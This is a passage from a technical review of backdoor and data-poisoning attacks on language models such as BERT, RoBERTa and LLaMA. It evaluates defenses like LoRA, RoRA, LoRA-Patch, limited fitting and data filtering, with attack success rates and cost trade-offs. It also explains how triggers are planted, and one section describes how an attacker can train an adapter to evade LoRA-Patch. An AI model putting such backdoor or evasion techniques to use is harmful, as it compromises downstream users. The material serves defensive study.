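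One measure of a matrix's size is its largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch an input of length 1. Let σ_pre be this value for the poisoned pretrained weights W and σ_Δ the value for LoRA's update ΔW. LoRA multiplies its update by a constant s before adding it, so the final weights are W + sΔW.

Now take a simple linear classifier and a triggered input of length 1. Three numbers between 0 and 1 describe the contest between the correct label and the attacker's:

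- ρ_bd is how strongly the poisoned weights favor the attacker's label on the triggered input.
- ρ_cl is how strongly the update favors the correct label on the same input without the trigger.
- ρ_tr is how much adding the trigger can change the update's contribution.

The poisoned weights push toward the attacker's label in proportion to ρ_bd σ_pre. The update pushes toward the correct label by at least s(ρ_cl − ρ_tr)σ_Δ on the same scale. If ρ_cl is larger than ρ_tr, the correct label therefore wins whenever

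$$s > s^\star = \frac{\rho_{bd}}{\rho_{cl}-\rho_{tr}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{pre}}{\sigma_\Delta}$$

As an invented example, let σ_pre be 20 and σ_Δ be 1, with ρ_bd = 0.5, ρ_cl = 0.4 and ρ_tr = 0.2. The threshold is then 2.5 × 20 = 50. Luong and Chen trained BERT and RoBERTa at rank 8 with a setting that gives s = 2, which is far below this threshold. If the update did not respond to the trigger (ρ_tr = 0), the threshold would drop to 25.

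The proof has a small error. It assumes that the backdoor's strength is at least ρ_bd, but the argument only works if the strength is at most ρ_bd. The formula still holds if ρ_bd is treated as the exact strength on a given input.

The formula includes the size of the update but not its rank. A low learning rate or a short run usually produces a smaller σ_Δ and so a higher threshold. This suggests that these forms of limited fitting preserve a planted backdoor for much the same reason LoRA does.

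### Do the measurements fit?

In BERT and RoBERTa, the largest singular value of LoRA's updates was far below that of the pretrained weights in every layer measured. The updates also overlapped slightly with the leading directions of the pretrained weights, some of which may respond to the trigger.

Luong and Chen then trained a backdoored LLaMA with LoRA on SST-2 and increased s afterward. The attack success rate of an inserted trigger word stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply, as expected if there is a threshold. At s = 128, clean accuracy also fell, so enlarging the update alone isn't a usable defense.

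Their explanation for why the updates contribute so little is less convincing. They say a poisoned model may already do the task, which leaves LoRA little to learn. A BERT model poisoned on one set of film reviews did classify 86% of CR, a set of customer reviews, correctly before any fine-tuning on it. But the LLaMA model poisoned on IMDB scored only about 51% on SST-2 before fine-tuning, no better than guessing. LoRA had plenty to learn in that case, and the ASR was still 100%.

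It would also help to know how large the updates from full fine-tuning are. If they are just as small, size can't explain why full fine-tuning forgets more.

### RoRA: making LoRA's update count for more

Luong and Chen's method, Regularized Low-Rank Adaptation (RoRA), changes LoRA in three ways:

1. During training, it randomly drops a share of the pretrained weights, usually 10%. The LoRA update has to do more of the task itself, which should raise ρ_cl.
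2. It adds a penalty that discourages overlap between the update and the pretrained weights, to lower ρ_tr.
3. After training, it enlarges the update in the top three layers until its largest singular value matches that of the pretrained weights.

With the update written as BA, and with U and V holding the left and right singular vectors of the pretrained weights, the penalty is

$$\Omega = \lVert U^{\top}B\rVert_F^2 + \lVert AV\rVert_F^2$$

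where the subscript F means that the squares of all the entries are added up. Taken literally, this can't do what it is meant to do. For a square weight matrix, U and V contain a full set of perpendicular directions, so multiplying by them only rotates B and A, and the penalty shrinks the update equally in every direction. It can steer the update away from particular directions only if U and V hold just the leading singular vectors.

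RoRA worked well on SST-2 all the same. The backdoors came from IMDB, and each cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR:

| Model and trigger | Plain LoRA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, inserted word | 92.00% / 99.70% | 92.46% / 7.48% |
| BERT, inserted sentence | 92.49% / 100% | 91.65% / 10.45% |
| RoBERTa, inserted word | 95.71% / 99.74% | 95.99% / 6.49% |
| RoBERTa, inserted sentence | 95.68% / 87.09% | 95.83% / 17.05% |
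| LLaMA, inserted word | 95.94% / 100% | 93.74% / 2.31% |
| LLaMA, inserted sentence | 96.10% / 100% | 94.29% / 11.88% |

These results are the best evidence that low rank alone doesn't prevent forgetting, since the RoBERTa and BERT updates had a rank of only 8. On RoBERTa, RoRA also kept the ASR of the inserted word low across a wide range of ranks, though it rose slightly at rank 64.

Dropping pretrained weights seems to matter most. With that change alone, the inserted sentence had an attack success rate of 12.76% on LLaMA and 65.68% on RoBERTa. With the penalty alone, the rate was above 93% on both models.

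The comparison favors RoRA, though, because Luong and Chen copied the plain LoRA figures from Zhao and colleagues but reported the best of several runs for their own method. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which run is best. RoRA is also sensitive to the share of weights dropped. Dropping 5% instead of 10% left an ASR of 54.13% on LLaMA, and dropping 30% cut clean accuracy to 88.63% while sharply raising the ASR.

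Backdoors were harder to remove on CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Full fine-tuning left the ASR above 98% for both inserted triggers on all three models. RoRA lowered the inserted word's ASR to about 5% on BERT and RoBERTa and 30.24% on LLaMA, but the inserted sentence's ASR was still 60.06% on BERT and 74.90% on RoBERTa.

### When the backdoor comes in an adapter

Developers also download LoRA adapters and attach them to a model they already have. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, hosted more than 3,000 adapters for the Llama series alone, according to *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025). The adapter may carry a backdoor even if the base model is trustworthy.

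*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained adapters on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with 5% of the data poisoned so that a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning the adapter further on clean data hardly helped. Averaged over five attacks on Llama 3 8B, the attack success rate was 76.77% before and 78.38% after.

Their own defense, LoRA-Patch, leaves the base model's and the adapter's weights unchanged and modifies the model's activations as it runs. At each layer, the defender averages the activations on harmful prompts and subtracts the average on harmless ones. This gives a "refusal direction", which roughly separates requests the model should refuse from the rest. Backdoored adapters shifted this direction further from the base model's than a clean adapter did. LoRA-Patch therefore adds a fixed vector, pointing mainly along the base model's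 refusal direction, to the activations in the last eight layers.

| Model | ASR: no defense | ASR: LoRA-Patch | Math accuracy: no defense | Math accuracy: LoRA-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.77% | 38.97% | 72.27% | 70.27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.74% | 40.20% | 70.60% | 69.20% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.18% | 50.11% | 59.68% | 57.40% |

The patch takes about 15 seconds to build and doesn't require knowing the trigger, but an attack that works 40% of the time is still a serious problem. For adapters trained on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the patch lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on Mistral only from 78.59% to 71.12%. An attacker who expects the defense can also train the adapter to keep the base model's refusal directions. For the simplest trigger on Llama 3 8B, this raised the ASR after patching from 21.21% to 60.61%.

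The patch pushes toward refusal whether or not the trigger is present, so some of the improvement may come from the model refusing more often in general. Measuring math accuracy wouldn't detect this. The method also seems unlikely to help against a backdoor unrelated to refusals, such as one that reverses the model's verdict on whether a film review is positive.

### Poison in both the weights and the data

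A developer could download a backdoored model and then fine-tune it on a poisoned dataset. Limited fitting would help keep the model from learning the backdoor in the data, but it would also preserve the one already in the weights. Full fine-tuning at a high learning rate would weaken the existing backdoor but make it easier for the model to learn the new one. The theoretical argument that LoRA resists backdoors in the training data doesn't apply here, because it assumes a clean starting model.

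None of the studies discussed here tests a model that already contains a backdoor and is then fine-tuned on poisoned data. Zhao and colleagues assume clean fine-tuning data, as do Luong and Chen, while Zhu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues assume clean weights. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* and Cinà and colleagues also describe poisoned weights and poisoned data as separate settings.

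The worst case may be an attacker who poisons both the downloaded model and the fine-tuning data, using the same trigger in each. The poisoned examples would then only have to maintain a backdoor that already works, which probably takes fewer examples than teaching a new one.

If the trigger in the downloaded weights differs from the one in the fine-tuning data, limited fitting might work alongside Zhao and colleagues' detector. Assigning random labels removes the attacker's false labels along with the true ones, so poisoned data shouldn't stop the detector from recognizing the trigger in the weights. Limited fitting would have to keep the model from learning the trigger in the data, since the detector wouldn't be expected to catch it. An experiment could test this combination by using a different trigger in each source and reporting a separate ASR for each.

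## What does limited fitting cost, and how can a defender choose the settings?

Limited fitting typically lowers a text classifier's clean accuracy by a few points, and it can lower accuracy far more on rare kinds of input. Choosing the settings is difficult because the defender can measure clean accuracy but can't measure the attack success rate (ASR) without knowing the trigger. Two settings with nearly the same clean accuracy can differ by 50 points in ASR.

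### What a loss of two points can buy

Suppose a developer is fine-tuning RoBERTa on SST-2 and will accept a loss of up to two points of clean accuracy. Unknown to the developer, an attacker has poisoned the data using an inserted sentence as the trigger. The results of Zhu and colleagues for this attack include three settings that fit the budget:

| Restriction | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | ASR after |
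|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs instead of 10 | 94.89% | 93.03% | 86.95% |
| Learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 94.78% | 93.03% | 94.08% |
| Bottleneck of 1 instead of 32 | 94.56% | 92.81% | 42.21% |

In each case, the developer sees 32 to 34 more mistakes on the 1,821 test sentences, but only the bottleneck does much to weaken the backdoor.

Even a developer who picked the bottleneck could easily miss the best width. Narrowing it from 32 to 4 lowers accuracy by 0.6 points, and narrowing it to 2 lowers accuracy by 2.19, just over the two-point limit. Someone who tightens the restriction one step at a time would therefore stop at 4, where the ASR is still 98.36%. The model with a width of 1 got only eight more sentences right than the one with a width of 2, which may well be chance. With a test set this size, sampling error alone can shift each accuracy figure by about one point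 either way, so the two-point limit is not much larger than the noise.

The choice of method hardly matters when the trigger is Bible style. The strictest settings within two points are one epoch, a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ and a bottleneck of 4, and each leaves an ASR between 61% and 62%. A developer who tested only on Bible style would have no reason to prefer the bottleneck.

### One setting for every attack

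When Zhu and colleagues compared limited fitting with four filters, the restriction changed with the attack. The table adds a row for a bottleneck of 1 used throughout, taken from their other experiments:

| Defense on RoBERTa and SST-2 | ASR: words | ASR: sentence | ASR: syntax | ASR: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | 10.20% | 99.89% | 86.29% | 81.58% |
| RAP | 82.89% | 87.61% | 91.67% | 85.53% |
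| Limited fitting, as reported in the comparison | 7.89% | 42.21% | 42.11% | 42.21% |
| Limited fitting, bottleneck of 1 throughout | 11.62% | 42.21% | 42.11% | 60.86% |

With a single setting, limited fitting does slightly worse than ONION against inserted words but still much better against the other triggers. Changing the setting to suit the attack mainly improved the Bible-style result, by about 19 points. But choosing a bottleneck of 1 also takes hindsight, since a developer watching only clean accuracy might have stopped at 4.

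The filters' results vary more between studies than this table suggests. RAP, which looks for predictions that survive an added disturbance, left an ASR of 87.61% for the inserted sentence here. For BERT on SST-2, Wu and colleagues measured 27.19%, while Jiang and colleagues measured 99.89%. If the lowest figure is right, RAP is better than limited fitting against this trigger, so the ranking depends heavily on how researchers implement the filter.

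Jiang and colleagues also ran the bottleneck version of limited fitting themselves, on BERT and three datasets. They relied on a public software library and don't mention tuning the method for each attack:

| Dataset | Largest loss of clean accuracy | ASR: words | ASR: sentence | ASR: syntax | ASR: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.00 points | 16.59% | 90.89% | 48.60% | 58.37% |
| OLID | 0.55 points | 19.71% | 81.66% | 56.90% | 43.78% |
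| AG News | 0.42 points | 17.79% | 89.37% | 68.77% | 66.34% |

Without a defense, the inserted words and the inserted sentence both had an attack success rate of 100% on every dataset. Limited fitting removed most of the word backdoor with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but left the sentence backdoor largely intact. On SST-2, clean accuracy fell by 1.00 points in the word attack and 0.05 points in the sentence attack. On OLID, the loss was larger in the sentence attack. A small loss of clean accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the defense has worked.

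### Rare but legitimate patterns

Limited fitting makes it harder for a model to learn anything rare, including patterns the developer wants it to learn. The clearest evidence comes from the test in which Zhu and colleagues mixed a few hundred news stories into the SST-2 reviews. When they narrowed the bottleneck from 32 to 1, accuracy fell by about two points on the reviews and 24 points on the news stories. The error rate rose by less than half on the reviews but became more than six times as high on the news stories.

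A developer who looks only at overall accuracy could miss most of this damage. If the test data had the same mix as the training data, news stories would make up 6.3% of it, and a loss of 24 points on them would lower overall accuracy by only 1.5 points. In a real product, the rare group might be posts in a dialect or a new kind of spam. Developers who use limited fitting should measure accuracy separately for any rare group they care about.

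The restriction can also hurt a rare task more than it hurts the backdoor. Lowering the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ cut accuracy on the news stories from 93.05% to 78.82%. In the separate backdoor experiment, the same change lowered the ASR of the inserted sentence only from 99.89% to 94.08%. The attacker had more examples, 692 against 464, and a much easier pattern to teach, because recognizing a fixed sentence is simpler than sorting stories into four topics. Attackers can choose a trigger that is easy to learn, but developers have no such choice over the rare cases their model must handle.

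If the rare examples come from a trusted source, the developer could repeat each one several times in the training data. That should offset some of the loss, though these experiments don't test it. Repeating untrusted data would also multiply the poisoned examples.

### Losses on larger and more complicated tasks

Classifying film reviews is easy for a pretrained model, so results on SST-2 probably understate how much limited fitting hurts performance on harder tasks. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a better idea of how much performance developers lose on large instruction datasets. The company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one epoch on instruction-following and reasoning data, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and several learning rates for each rank.

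With full fine-tuning and high-rank LoRA, the loss fell in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps T:

$$L(T) \approx a - b\ln T$$

Stopping after half the steps therefore raises the loss by b ln 2, and stopping after a tenth raises it by b ln 10, about 3.3 times as much. Each later step lowers the loss by less, but the curve has no plateau, so stopping early always leaves the loss higher.

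LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. On larger ones, low-rank adapters kept up at first and then learned more slowly, and they fell behind sooner at lower ranks. This helps developers who want to save memory, but it makes LoRA less promising as a defense. Even at rank 1, LoRA has about three million trainable parameters on Llama 3.1 8B. If that is enough to learn a useful amount of instruction data, it is probably enough to learn a simple trigger too.

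Older studies found larger losses. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which LoRA averaged 1.96 points below full fine-tuning across more than 100 tasks. It also cites a 2024 study of instruction tuning on Llama 2 7B, in which LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning at ranks 16 and 64 and matched it only at rank 256. Differences in setup may explain part of the disagreement. Thinking Machines tuned the learning rate for each rank and found that LoRA did worse when applied only to the attention layers, a common choice in earlier work.

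The learning rate matters especially to a defender because, as *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) also reports, LoRA is more sensitive to it than full fine-tuning is. Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. An ordinary rate for full fine-tuning therefore already limits how closely LoRA fits the data.

The largest losses appear in Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*. They trained models to guide customers through multi-step procedures, such as booking a trip, in which the next step depends on the customer's answers. Another language model then rated 200 test conversations per setting from 1 to 5 for how correctly the model had followed the procedure:

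| Procedure | Model | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking, 14 steps | Qwen 2.5 3B | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Zoom support, 14 steps | Qwen3-8B | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Insurance claims, 55 steps | Qwen3-8B | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |

On travel booking, the rank-32 LoRA model often skipped steps or left out required information, but the usual warning signs were missing. It reached the end of 99% of conversations, and its loss on held-out conversations was lower than the fully fine-tuned model's (0.81 against 0.89). A developer who judged the models by held-out loss would have concluded that LoRA was the better choice.

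Low rank may not fully explain the gap, since the travel-booking score fell as the rank rose. Dennis and colleagues also list LoRA as trained for 20 epochs, even though its held-out loss was lowest after three. If they tested the final weights, overfitting could account for part of the gap. Full fine-tuning reached its lowest held-out loss after two to four epochs, so a defender with similar tasks has only a few epochs to cut.

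### Choosing settings with a planted trigger

A developer could estimate the missing ASR by planting a harmless trigger in a copy of the dataset:

1. Pick a trigger, such as a fixed sentence, add it to some training examples and give them the wrong label.
2. Train the model at several settings. For each one, measure clean accuracy, accuracy on rare groups and the ASR of the planted trigger.
3. Train at the same settings without the planted examples, and test on the same triggered inputs to find out how many "successes" are ordinary mistakes.
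4. Choose a setting, discard the models trained with the planted trigger, and train the final model on the original data.

None of the studies discussed here tests this procedure, but their results suggest how to run it. The planted trigger should be strong. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a bottleneck of 1 held inserted words to 11.62% but left the sentence and syntax triggers above 42%, so a developer who had planted only words might have wrongly considered the model safe. A rare harmless task, such as the news stories, would be a poor substitute for a trigger because it can be much harder to learn. The developer should plant as many examples as a real attacker plausibly could. Even then, the test does not guarantee protection against a stronger trigger.

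The developer still has to make what Wan and colleagues call a "judgment call" about how much accuracy the protection is worth. A rough calculation can at least make the judgment explicit. Let p be the probability that the data is poisoned, M the number of triggered inputs an attacker would send, and N the number of ordinary inputs. If a successful attack does h times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the restriction is worthwhile when

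$$p\,M\,h\times(\text{reduction in ASR}) > N\times(\text{loss of clean accuracy})$$

Suppose that p = 1%, M = 1,000 and N = 100,000. Against the sentence trigger, narrowing the bottleneck from 32 to 1 lowers the ASR by about 58 points and clean accuracy by 1.75 points. On average, it would prevent about six successful attacks but cause 1,750 more ordinary mistakes, so it is worthwhile only if a successful attack is at least about 300 times as harmful as a mistake. For cutting ten epochs to two, that ratio would be about 1,400, because the cut lowers accuracy slightly more and prevents far fewer attacks. If the developer thought the data had a 20% chance of being poisoned, the ratio for the bottleneck would drop to 15. The restriction could then be justified for a fraud filter trained on anonymous uploads, but hardly for a film-review classifier trained on data from a trusted source.

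### Filtering the data as well

Filtering and limited fitting seem to work best under different conditions. In one test, Jiang and colleagues poisoned only 0.7% of SST-2, about 48 examples, with an inserted sentence, which gave an ASR of 92.37% without a defense. Five filters, including CUBE, left the ASR between 89% and 97%, while limited fitting lowered it to 38.27% with almost no loss of clean accuracy. In their main experiments, where the poison ratio was apparently 10%, CUBE, which removes examples that the model represents unusually, lowered the sentence trigger's ASR to 30.81%, while limited fitting left it at 90.89%.

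This suggests filtering the data first and then limiting how closely the model fits what remains. If a filter removed 93% of 692 poisoned examples, about 48 would be left, few enough for limited fitting to help substantially. The ASR might be higher than 38%, though, because the examples that escape a filter aren't a random sample. These studies tested each defense separately, so the benefit of combining them is still a guess.

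Filtering the data as well as limiting fitting may lower accuracy further. On AG News, CUBE lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 to 7.4 points, depending on the attack. Wan and colleagues' loss filter had to discard about 315 examples to remove half of the 100 poisoned ones, so about 265 of the discarded examples were legitimate. Many of those were probably unusual or difficult, and limited fitting already makes such examples harder to learn. With only a few hundred flagged examples, a developer could read them and put the legitimate ones back.

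Filtering the data before training is also safer than relying on checking the finished model, because Yan and colleagues found that weakly trained backdoors are often harder for existing detectors to find.

Jiang and colleagues propose a defense that may avoid much of this trade-off. It trains only the word embeddings, flags the tokens whose embeddings change most, and overwrites the most altered parts of those embeddings in the trained model with values from a meaningless padding token. A short round of training on a small clean dataset then repairs some of the damage. On SST-2, this left ASRs of 5.50% to 6.79% for the word, sentence and style attacks and 24.36% for the syntax attack, while clean accuracy fell by less than a point. In the test with 0.7% poison, the ASR was 7.36%. These are the developers' own results, and the method needs some trusted data, but it blocked attacks much better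 than limited fitting did, with a similar loss of accuracy.
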